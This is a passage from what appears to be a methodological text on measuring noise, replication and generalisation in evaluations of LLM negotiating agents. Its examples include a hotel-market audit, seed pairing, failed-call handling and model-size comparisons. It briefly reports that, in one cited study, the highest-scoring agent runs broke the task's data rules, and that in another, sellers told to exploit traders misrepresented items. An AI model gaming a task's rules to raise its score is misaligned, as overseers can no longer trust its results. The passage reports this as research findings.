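- Buyers differ, and a rule that helps one guest may do nothing for another.
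- The language model draws its words at random.
- The simulator may make draws of its own, such as which customer arrives first or how much customers want to buy.

Repeating a run measures only the variation from sources that change between repeats. In the hotel market, the first two sources matter most because the code that chooses the buyer's deal is deterministic.

### Rerunning the four best results

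Zhu and Chang tested how much luck affected the results with the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. They picked the four guests for whom the two rules together had raised welfare the most, and ran three new conversations for each guest with the rules and three without, 24 in all.

| Guest | Original gain | Average gain in the new generations |
|---|---|---|
| A | +251 | +83.7 |
| B | +191 | -68.3 |
| C | +270 | 0 |
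| D | +204 | +135 |
| Mean | +229 | +37.6 |

The average gain fell by 84%, and one guest's gain became a loss. The 95% bootstrap interval for the new average runs from -34.2 to 109.3.

Zhu and Chang also split the variation among the 24 welfare scores by source. Differences between repeated conversations with the same guest in the same arm accounted for 49.9%, even at a low temperature of 0.2. Differences between guests accounted for 24.1%, differences in how guests responded to the rules for 21.1%, and the rules' average effect for only 4.9%.

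Lowering the temperature to zero would probably not have solved the problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at 500 programming tasks. Scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and they still varied at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word ranks first. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these early differences led to different solutions.

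This noise doesn't always matter. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use images and software tools, repeated its full runs three times for two models. The scores had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, and the models kept their ranks. Noise of about one point can be ignored when two models score ten points apart, but not when they score one point apart.

### The winner's curse

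The four guests' gains shrank because Zhu and Chang had picked them for being large. A guest can get into the top four because the rules really help that guest, because the conversations happened to go well with the rules or badly without them, or both. Only the real benefit carries over to new conversations, so results picked for being large tend to shrink when repeated, an effect called the winner's curse.

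Chance alone can make some guests appear to gain far more from the rules than they did. Suppose the rules added exactly 24 for every guest, and chance shifted each guest's measured gain by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 81, roughly what the interval for all 30 guests implies. The top four measured gains would then average about 150.

The four original gains add up to 916, more than the total of 714 for all 30 guests (30 × 23.8), so the other 26 guests lost about 8 each on average. Recalculating the overall average with the repeated results for only these four would still be wrong, because some guests with large losses were probably unlucky and nobody reran them. The average over all 30 guests isn't subject to this form of the winner's curse, because Zhu and Chang included every guest whatever the result. Their test undermines claims about which guests the rules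 help more than it undermines the average of +23.8.

A platform that tries several rules and adopts the best one faces the same problem. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let s be the standard deviation of the rules' true effects and e the standard deviation of the independent error in measuring each one. If both follow normal distributions, the best-looking of K rules looks better than it is by an average of

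$$\left(1-\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\right)\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K,$$

where κ is the expected value of the largest of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 when K is 4. With s = 10 and e = 15, the winner of four rules appears to beat the four-rule average by 18.6. Its true advantage averages 5.7, and the other 12.9 is luck.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best. When a system used the same 16 questions for every selection, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

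The top-scoring runs can also contain a disproportionate share of the errors. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. An auditor should therefore read the transcripts of the best runs before trying to explain their results.

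### Working out the precision by hand

To analyse the repeated hotel test correctly, we average the three generations for each guest in each arm, then subtract the average without the rules from the average with them. This leaves one number per guest: 83.7, -68.3, 0 and 135.

Their mean is 37.6, and they differ from it by 46.1, -105.9, -37.6 and 97.4. The squares of these differences add up to about 24,241. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of guests) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 89.9. The standard error of the mean is then

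$$\frac{89.9}{\sqrt{4}} = 45.0.$$

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of this size and noise would usually find. "Usually" here means 80% of the time, using the common 5% threshold for statistical significance. With four guests, a result has to be 3.18 standard errors from zero to pass that threshold, and the true effect has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger still for most studies to pass:

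$$(3.18 + 0.84) \times 45.0 = 180.9$$

This is nearly five times the measured gain. It also exceeds the average first-best welfare across the 60 profiles, which is 169.1, so the test could reliably detect only an effect larger than the full value of an average guest's best deal.

To find out how many guests would be needed to detect a gain of 37.6, replace 3.18 with 1.96, the value for large samples:

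$$N \approx \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 89.9}{37.6}\right)^2 \approx 45$$

This estimate of the standard deviation is rough because it comes from only four numbers. If the values are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 335, and the study would then need from about 15 guests to more than 600. These four guests were also picked for their extreme results, so they may vary more than other guests. The original run of 30 guests, with one generation each, implies a standard deviation of about 81. At that level, detecting the run's average gain of 23.8 would take about 90 guests.

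The bootstrap interval of -34.2 to 109.3 also makes the test look more precise than it was. The bootstrap resamples only the four observed values, and the interval's limits are the average of the lowest two and the average of the highest two. A standard interval for four values is 37.6 ± 3.18 × 45.0, or -105 to 181.

### Flipping the signs

The sign-flip test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed. If the rules had no effect, chance would determine which arm did better for each guest, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Four guests give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of signs. Guest C's difference is zero, so flipping its sign changes nothing and each average below occurs twice.

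| Guest A (83.7) | Guest B (68.3) | Guest D (135) | Average over four guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 71.8 |
| + | - | + | 37.6 (observed) |
| - | + | + | 29.9 |
| + | + | - | 4.3 |
| - | - | + | -4.3 |
| + | - | - | -29.9 |
| - | + | - | -37.6 |
| - | - | - | -71.8 |

Four of the eight rows are at least as far from zero as 37.6. They account for 8 of the 16 combinations, so the two-sided p-value is 8/16 = 0.50. If the rules had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur half the time.

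This test could not have produced a significant result with four guests. Even if all four had gained, the observed combination and its exact opposite would be equally far from zero, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. The minimum is 0.0625 with five guests and 0.031 with six. A researcher can calculate the minimum before running the experiment.

### Generations are not extra guests

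Treating the 24 conversations as 12 pairs from 12 different guests would overstate the number of guests tested. Based on Zhu and Chang's figures, it would cut the standard error from 45 to about 35 and, because the sample would appear larger, lower the multiplier for the interval from 3.18 to 2.20. The interval would shrink to about -39 to 114, roughly half its proper width.

This mistake is called pseudo-replication, and it gets worse with more repetition. With 100 generations for each of the four guests in each arm, the false standard error would be about 6. The correct one would be about 34, because the four guests would still respond differently to the rules. Zhicheng Lin warns psychologists about a similar error, counting repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people.

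*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. An interval that treated a model's 495 attempts as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, the data could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

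But the right unit depends on the question. If only those 99 problems mattered, the same interval would have been about twice as wide as necessary, because it includes lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise. A hotel platform wants to know about future guests, so it should use guests as its unit.

In markets where many agents trade with each other, the unit to count is usually the whole market. One seller's price cut affects every rival, so five firms in one market aren't five independent tests. Karten and colleagues ran 15 firms in each setting of their price war, but those firms came from only three markets.

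*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) correctly treats the market, rather than the trading period, as the unit of analysis. It compares five ways of organising trade between four AI buyers and four AI sellers, using four models. Each combination of model and trading rules was run in ten markets of five periods each, giving 200 markets and 1,000 market periods. Chupilkin calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole markets, because agents see what happened in earlier periods. The differences between trading rules were still clear with these intervals. Markets that collected sealed bids and matched them centrally achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 56.4% for bargaining in random pairs.

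Identical copies of a model can stop being independent once they talk to each other. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave groups of eight copies a budget to discuss for 30 rounds. The conversations also changed the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire. In the worst case, agents within a group were so similar that eight provided about as much information as four independent ones. Some groups showed no such similarity, but a researcher can't know this in advance. Zheng and colleagues therefore count each group as one observation. They also note that comparing three runs with three others can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two sets of three.

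### More guests or more conversations?

If money allows 270 conversations, a researcher can test 135 guests once in each arm, or 45 guests three times. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the rule's true effect between guests, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance that chance adds to the difference between one conversation with the rule and one without. With N guests and k generations per arm, the variance of the average effect is

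$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right).$$

More generations reduce only the second term, while more guests reduce both. Zhu and Chang's figures for the four guests imply that $\sigma_b^2$ is about 4,500 and $\sigma_w^2$ about 10,800. Detecting a gain of 37.6 would then require:

| Generations per guest in each arm | Guests | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 170 |
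| 2 | 55 | 220 |
| 3 | 45 | 270 |
| 10 | 31 | 620 |

One generation per guest is the cheapest design if new guests cost nothing. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats when they do cost something. If a new guest costs $c_p$ and a pair of conversations costs $c_g$, it is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

Three generations would be best in the hotel market if creating a guest took about as many resources as running four pairs of conversations. A program creates the guests, so each one probably takes far fewer.

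In the corrected hotel experiment, one generation per guest was a reasonable way to estimate the average effect. The intervals already include the noise from single conversations, because each guest's result contains it. But measuring how much of a guest's result is due to chance takes more than one generation. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs in a pilot for this. Zhu and Chang call for at least three generations per guest in a confirmatory study, with the guests chosen in advance. An auditor could run three generations for a small random group of guests and spend the rest of the budget on new guests.

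How much repetition helps also depends on what is being measured. Zhou and colleagues measured each model's score separately and found that unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14%. In the hotel figures, it would narrow the interval for the rules' effect by up to 46%. The reduction is larger there because pairing removes guest effects that are the same in both arms, so chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in many comparisons between models. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing or repetition, but only by 2 to 4 points with both.

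Some studies are limited to one task, so they need many repeats. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. It would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to reliably detect the differences they saw.

### Using the same seed in both arms

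Researchers can also pair the simulator's random draws by running both arms with the same seed. If a seed produces unusually rich customers, for example, both arms get them and their wealth affects the comparison less. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) gives the size of the benefit. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes with and without the rule, and n is the number of seeds,

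$$\text{Var(paired)} = \text{Var(independent)} - \frac{2}{n}\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0).$$

When outcomes vary equally in both arms and have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 - ρ. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth, so 44 paired runs are as informative as 440 independent ones. Pairing makes no difference if the correlation is zero and makes the estimate less precise if it is negative.

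Sharma tested this in a simulated economy where a government learns a tax policy for 100 households, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the six correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and five were above 0.9. In one setting, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was -0.052 to -0.027 with pairing and -0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero.

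These gains depend on the seed controlling most of the randomness, but in a market of language models it may control only the simulator's randomness. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four language-model agents run the retailer, distributor, factory and supplier in a supply chain. The seed fixes customer demand but not the models' choices. To measure how much each company magnifies swings in demand, Amar divides the variance of the company's orders by the variance of customer demand.

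The table shows this ratio for two sets of games in which a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods. Both sets used the model GPT-6 Luna with the same prompts, seeds and settings, and no calls to the model failed.

| Seed | Factory, first run | Factory, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
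| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The supplier's ratio rose 17-fold between identical games with seed 1. With seed 3, the ratio was the highest of any seed in the first run and the lowest in the second, so runs with the same seed showed no sign of the positive correlation that pairing requires. Amar attributes these changes to the way a supply chain magnifies small differences in early decisions.

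The differences also affected the conclusions. In the first set, the factory's ratio was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, although some calls had failed in the games without a fire. In the second set, the fire appeared to increase the ratio about sixfold, from 17.1 to 99.4. Other results were similar in the rerun. Both models that Amar reran magnified demand more at every stage than a script that only passed on the orders it received.

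Fixing the random numbers the model uses to choose words might help. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) studies a way to do this when comparing two models. For each candidate word, the software adds a random number to the logarithm of the word's probability, then picks the word with the highest total. Both models use the same random numbers, so they tend to pick the same word when their probabilities are similar. In a hotel conversation this would work best at the start, because once a rule changes one question, the two arms have different texts and the shared numbers no longer apply to the same choices.

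Another option is to start both arms from the same saved market. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran three second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then copied each one and gave 20 of its agents different instructions for another week. Sellers told to exploit other traders completed more deals for items that were unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Such deals rose from 15.4% to 33.4% of their agreed deals, and the share rose in all three markets. Deadline pressure had a smaller effect. Certain seller failures, such as promising one item to two people, affected 19% of the tested buyers' completed purchases overall, up from 14%, but the share did not rise in one of the markets.

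Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, and calculated their intervals by resampling agents within the markets. Those intervals don't measure how much the results would vary if the same week were run again. This matters more for the deadline result than for the larger effect of telling agents to cheat.

A simple way to test whether sharing seeds improves precision is to run one arm twice with the same seeds. If the two runs differ as much as runs with different seeds do, sharing seeds does not help. Pairing by guest can still improve precision, as it does in the hotel market.

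### Calls that fail

Repeating an experiment won't correct a fault that affects one arm more than the other. In Amar's first round, 22 of the 288 calls to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, as did 8 of the 288 to GPT-6 Luna. The software recorded each failure both as a decision to order nothing and as a broken rule. Without a separate count of failed calls, these would have looked like the agents' own behavior.

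A hotel encounter needs five messages: two questions, two answers and an offer. If each call failed independently at DeepSeek's first-round rate of 7.6%, about a third of encounters would contain at least one failure.

Suppose a rule has no effect, and average welfare is 112 per guest in both arms when everything works. The rule makes the prompt longer, so 8% of encounters fail with it and 2% without it. If the software records every failure as no sale, the measured averages are 103.0 and 109.8, and the rule appears to reduce welfare by about 7. In general, with failure rates $f_1$ and $f_0$ and true averages $W_1$ and $W_0$,

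$$\text{measured effect} = (1-f_1)W_1 - (1-f_0)W_0.$$

This assumes that failures are equally likely for valuable and less valuable encounters. If failures were more common without the rule, the same mistake would produce a false gain.

How to treat a failed call depends on why it failed. Luna's first-round failures came from a limit on how many requests the account could send per minute, which had nothing to do with the agent, so an auditor should rerun such calls. Raising the limit on answer length reduced DeepSeek's failures to seven, but in each of those the model used its whole allowance of 12,000 tokens (word fragments) on hidden reasoning without giving an answer. These should stay in the results as failed sales, because a real customer using that model with the same limit would have the same problem. Chupilkin similarly treats unreadable answers as decisions not to trade, which is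 reasonable if the model is at fault.

Amar now records failed calls and their causes separately from the agents' decisions. A market study should report these counts for each arm and calculate the rule's effect twice, once counting failures as no sale and once after rerunning those encounters. If the two calculations differ on whether the rule helps, the failures need to be fixed before the result is interpreted.

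### What a new seed leaves unchanged

A result can be almost identical across seeds and still depend on a number a programmer chose. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a network of 80 agents whose behaviour follows equations. A language model proposes campaigns to persuade them to cooperate. In one arm, a governance system rejects manipulative campaigns, favours gentler ones and weakens their effect. In another, the program picks the campaign that should increase cooperation the most.

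Across five seeds per arm, governance raised the agents' autonomy score from 0.892 to 0.989, a difference 10.7 times the typical variation between seeds. For the study's overall ethical score, the difference was 4.9 times the typical variation. By convention, a ratio above 0.8 counts as large.

Every seed with governance beat every seed without it on these measures, which gives a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest possible with five seeds per arm. But de Curtò and de Zarzà made 15 comparisons, so the standard correction multiplies the p-value by 15, to 0.12. However large the effect, at least six seeds per arm were needed to reach significance after this correction.

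The more serious limitation is in the equations. The program calculates autonomy as

$$1 - 0.18 \times \text{average}(\text{exposure} \times \text{susceptibility}),$$

where exposure is the accumulated influence of the campaigns. The governance system multiplies each new dose of exposure by 0.70 and makes exposure fade faster. Some of the gain in autonomy therefore follows directly from how the program defines autonomy and governance. A new seed changes the random draws but never the 0.18 or the 0.70. de Curtò and de Zarzà did vary four other settings, and the arms kept their order each time, but they used only one language model and one type of network.

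The hotel market also has fixed choices, such as the price of each guest's alternative and the cost of breakfast. Running a thousand more conversations per guest would give a very precise estimate of the rules' effect on those guests, but 43 of the 60 profiles would still have negative outside options, and Qwen2.5 would still be the model for both the buyer and seller agents.

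## Trying new scenarios and other models

A rule that raises welfare for simulated hotel guests may not help car buyers, or hotels whose agents run on a different model. The auditor therefore has to test the rule in other scenarios and with other models.

### What to hold out, and from whom

Auditors need held-out cases, which nobody used to design or tune the rule or the agents, because people keep whatever works on the cases they can see.

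Suppose breakfast costs a hotel 18 per guest, the hotel includes it with every room, and every guest would book with or without it. A rule designer studies 100 guests, of whom 70 value breakfast at 12 and 30 at 25. Serving everyone loses 6 on each of the 70 and gains 7 on each of the 30, a net loss of 210. The designer therefore bans breakfast, and welfare rises by 2.1 per guest. At another hotel, 30 guests value breakfast at 12 and 70 at 25, so the same ban lowers welfare by 3.1 per guest. Testing the ban on more guests from the first hotel would confirm the gain there but not reveal this loss.

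A prompt writer can make the same mistake by rewriting the seller's instructions until the known guests get good deals. An agent trained on those guests can learn their tastes directly. The test cases should therefore be new to the designer, the prompt writer and any trained agent. They can be new in several ways:

| What is new | Hotel example | What a repeated gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
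| Profiles | More guests from the same generator | The gain doesn't depend on a few particular guests |
| Product type | Used cars or repair contracts | The gain doesn't depend on the values and costs of hotel rooms |
| Counterpart behaviour | Buyers who bluff or refuse to answer | The gain doesn't depend on a cooperative buyer |

The 30 held-out profiles in the hotel audit are new guests in the same market, so they cover only the first row.

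*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for cooperative AI agents that kept its test cases secret. Entrants knew how the scoring worked and practised on public scenarios in five simulated settings, one of which was haggling. The organisers then scored the finished agents on scenarios the entrants had never seen. They treated the rules of a setting and the other agents in it as separate parts, so they could change either one. Sometimes copies of an entrant's agent formed the majority of a group, and sometimes a single copy joined a group of unfamiliar agents. A marketplace audit could likewise publish its outcome measure and keep its test cases secret.

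### A menu tuned on the buyers

The hotel audit also includes a fixed menu, which offers every guest the same packages at the same prices. Zhu and Chang don't use this menu as a baseline for the agents because they tuned it on the distribution of buyers, while the agents had no practice and no market data.

An earlier example shows how unfair the comparison could be. Of 100 guests, 20 would pay up to 200 for a room and 80 would pay up to 130, and each room costs the hotel 100. With a menu tuned on these guests, the hotel charges 130, sells 100 rooms and produces welfare of 4,400. An agent that doesn't know how many guests would pay each price might reasonably try 160, which sells 20 rooms and produces welfare of 2,000. The 2,400 difference comes from knowing the market, not from any advantage of menus over conversation.

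Tuning can also reduce the hotel's earnings when the mix of guests changes. With 50 guests of each kind, the menu's price of 130 earns the hotel 3,000, while a price of 200 would earn 5,000. A fairer comparison would state the original mix of guests in the agent's prompt, then test both the agent and the menu on guests that weren't used to tune either one.

### Giving the information rule something to block

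In some scenarios, the behavior a rule blocks is rare. The standard hotel seller asks about one probing question in every six conversations, so the information rule would block about five questions across 30 guests. Even if each of those questions would have lost an average sale, worth 137.5, blocking them would add only 23 per guest. As Zhu and Chang note, finding no effect in a market with only two rounds of questions wouldn't show that protecting buyers' information is useless.

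An auditor could run the market with two, five and ten rounds of questions, using the same number in both arms, and count what the rule blocks each time. If the rule blocks far more in the longer conversations and welfare still doesn't change, the case against it is much stronger. A scripted seller that always asks about budget would guarantee the rule has something to block.

### Six kinds of counterpart

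TERMS-Bench, the negotiation benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, varies its scenarios systematically. The tested model negotiates a single price with a programmed counterpart in three situations: an ordinary negotiation, one where the counterpart is in more of a hurry, and one where no price suits both sides.

The model also faces six types of counterpart. Two are the hard bargainer and the one with noisy prices. The other four combine two features: how strongly the counterpart reacts to the model's recent offers, and whether the tone of its messages reveals its attitude. For each combination of situation and counterpart, the model is the buyer in half the cases and the seller in the rest, and each side opens equally often. That makes 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations with 25 cases each, or 1,800 cases in total.

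Every model runs once on each of the same 1,800 cases. Seeds also match cases across situations, so a negotiation that can succeed has a matching case with the same type of counterpart but no acceptable price. This makes it easier to see what caused a difference in the results.

Testing across the grid reveals weaknesses that testing against a single kind of counterpart would miss. All 13 language models captured less of the available gain when the counterpart's tone was informative than when it was neutral. Rankings also depended on difficulty. In the hardest of five groups of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth and GLM 5.1 from second to ninth.

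A guardrail study could use the same grid and test every combination both with and without the rule. The 25 cases for each combination would give only a rough estimate, but each type of counterpart appears in 300 cases, which is enough for a more useful comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also built a version with real products, using descriptions and price histories for 831 products from an Amazon catalogue to set the price limits. The median gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was 24.6% of the permitted price range in the invented cases, but only 1.3% in the Amazon cases. A model that guesses prices at random from that range would therefore rarely find an acceptable one in the Amazon cases, and the product's usual price becomes an important clue.

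Eleven models took both tests, and their rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the share of the available gain captured fell from 0.604 to 0.492 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and from 0.597 to 0.498 for Kimi K2.6, while it rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.694 to 0.710.

The Amazon version is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on invented prices. It is weaker evidence about real shopping, because the counterparts run the same program as before and their private limits are still simulated. Three of the catalogue's 14 categories (electronics, home improvement and "other") supply 85% of the cases. Stable rankings also don't show that a rule's effect would be stable. If a rule added 10 to every model's score in one market and took 10 from every score in another, the rankings would be identical in both.

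### Five ways to organise the same trade

The way a market organises trade is part of the scenario too. In the experiment by Chupilkin, four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept these numbers fixed and changed only the trading format:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
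- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post their own.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name take-it-or-leave-it prices.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name them.
- In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side names one price.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that each model achieved, based on ten markets per combination.

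| Format | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Gemini came first in the call market and in bilateral bargaining, but last by a wide margin in the continuous double auction. Claude Sonnet did much better than Gemini in that auction but much worse in bilateral bargaining. A study with only one format could have found either model to be the better trader, depending on the format.

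Part of the gap between formats comes from random pairing rather than the models. Pairing often matches traders who can't gain from a deal, such as the buyer with a value of 50 and the seller with a cost of 85. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did so, bilateral bargaining would achieve only 84.4% of the possible gain on average. Gemini's 81.0% is close to that ceiling. An auditor comparing a rule's effect across formats should calculate these ceilings first, because a rule can add little where traders are already near the limit.

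The formats also divided the gains differently. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers did. In both cases, the side that named the price gave most of the gain away. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, which had several rounds, it hardly mattered who proposed first. Buyers received 54% of the gains when they opened and 53% when sellers did. The hotel market is closer to Chupilkin's posted-offer format, since the seller makes a single offer. A rule that shifts money to buyers in that market may have more or less money to shift when guests can make counteroffers.

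### Testing the difference between two sizes

With identical software in every arm, the two hotel rules together changed welfare by +23.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model and by -13.9 for the 3-billion-parameter one. The interval for the larger model includes zero, so we can't conclude that the rules improve welfare even for that model. Claiming that the rules work for large models but not for small ones would also require a test of the difference between the two effects, because one effect can be statistically significant and the other not without the two differing significantly from each other.

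A rough version needs only the published intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are about 58.1/3.92 = 14.8 for the larger model and 21.0/3.92 = 5.4 for the smaller. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{14.8^2 + 5.4^2} \approx 15.8.$$

The difference between the two effects is 23.8 + 13.9 = 37.7, or about 2.4 standard errors. The same calculation gives the other comparisons:

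| Comparison | Difference in the rules' effect | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion minus 3 billion | 37.7 | 7 to 69 |
| 14 billion minus 1.5 billion | 16.6 | -17 to 50 |
| 3 billion minus 1.5 billion | -21.1 | -40 to -2 |

The first difference has a p-value of about 0.017. Multiplying by three to correct for the three comparisons raises it to about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the rules affect these two models differently.

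Zhu and Chang ran all three models with the same 30 guests, so they could do a better test with their own data. For each guest, they would subtract the rules' effect with the smaller model from the effect with the larger one, then bootstrap the 30 differences. This would be more precise than the rough version if the same guests tend to gain with both models.

Running only one generation per guest in each arm weakens any version of this test, because a few sales could account for most of the difference. The larger model's total gain of 714 is about the value of five sales, and the smaller model's total loss was 417. The smaller model's interval extends 12.3 below the estimate and only 8.7 above it, which suggests that a few guests with big losses had a large influence. Zhu and Chang reran conversations only with the larger model, so the noise in the smaller model's conversations is unknown.

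New guests would help. If the true difference is 37.7 and the noise stays the same, a test with about 41 guests would usually detect it. If the true difference is half as large, the test would need about 165. Even then, the result would apply only to the two models tested. As model size increases, the effect goes from +7.2 to -13.9 to +23.8, which isn't a trend. Testing one model per size couldn't establish a trend anyway.

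### What else changes with size

A larger model may respond differently to a rule because it follows instructions better, not because it bargains better. In the hotel market, code enforces the rules after the seller states an offer, so a small model can't break them, but it may keep proposing forbidden packages that the code has to repair. In the earlier breakfast example, one line of repair code could turn a gain of 6 into a loss of 54. If small models trigger the repair more often, that line may cause an apparent effect of model size.

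The auditor should count these repairs for each model. The auditor could also add a worked example of a valid offer to the prompt in both arms. If the gap between the models then shrinks, differences in how well they follow the rules probably explain part of it.

The number format may matter as well. The hotel audit used models compressed, or quantized, to four bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, and this may not have harmed all three model sizes equally.

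Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of customer-service agents. On telecom tasks, Gemma 4 31B's success rate barely changed, from 66.7% at 16 bits to 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. These errors had little effect on the success rate because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version was 16.7 points behind. They found no such damage in two Qwen 3.6 models, and size didn't predict which models would get worse. A hotel seller makes only one offer, so it has less chance to recover from a mistake than these agents did.

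Jang and colleagues kept the simulated customer at 16 bits, so only the agent's format varied. A hotel auditor could similarly run the seller in both formats against an unchanged buyer, with and without the rules.

The parser needs checking in such a comparison because it can change which model scores higher. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models on tasks where a tool temporarily fails. Neither format was consistently better. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of a Llama model often wrote out a sum where the task required a plain number, and the software accepted it. The 4-bit version did this much less often. Rescoring the same logs under a strict policy, which rejected these sums, reversed which version scored higher.

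### Crossing buyers and sellers

The hotel audit used the same model for the buyer and the seller, so changing the model's size changed both sides at once. This matters because *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that people with weaker agents lose significant amounts of money to people with stronger ones. A rule that protects buyers might look unnecessary in a test where the two sides are evenly matched.

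Two copies of the same model may also close deals unusually often. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series. GPT-4o did so in four of five simulated markets, and two Gemini 1.5 models did so in all five. These are old models, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, a market of identical agents would have fewer lost sales for a rule to prevent. Zhu and Chang suggest that the easiest test is to pair models from different families and keep the prompts unchanged.

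A fuller design would use four models, a small and a large one from each of two families, and test all 16 pairings of buyer and seller, including each model with itself. With 45 guests, two arms and one generation each, this would take 1,440 conversations. Averaging the rule's effect over buyers shows how the effect depends on the seller's model, and averaging over sellers shows how it depends on the buyer's. The guest remains the unit of analysis, since each of the 45 appears in every pairing.

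The same design separates the effect of using one model on both sides. Let $E_{AB}$ be the rule's effect when model A is the seller and model B is the buyer. Then

$$\text{same-model difference} = \frac{E_{AA} + E_{BB}}{2} - \frac{E_{AB} + E_{BA}}{2}.$$

Suppose the rule's effects are 10 and 14 when each of two models meets itself, and 24 and 20 when they meet each other. The averages are 12 and 22, a difference of -10, so testing only identical pairs would understate the rule's benefit by nearly half. If the four estimates are independent and equally noisy, this difference has the same standard error as a single pairing's effect, so detecting it takes no more guests than an ordinary test for an effect of the same size.

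### Sellers trained to negotiate

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) compared models of different sizes, taking many of these precautions. They trained four Gemma 4 models as sellers by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score as a model practises a task. The sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A deal scored between 0 and 1 depending on its value to the seller, and failing to agree scored -0.3.

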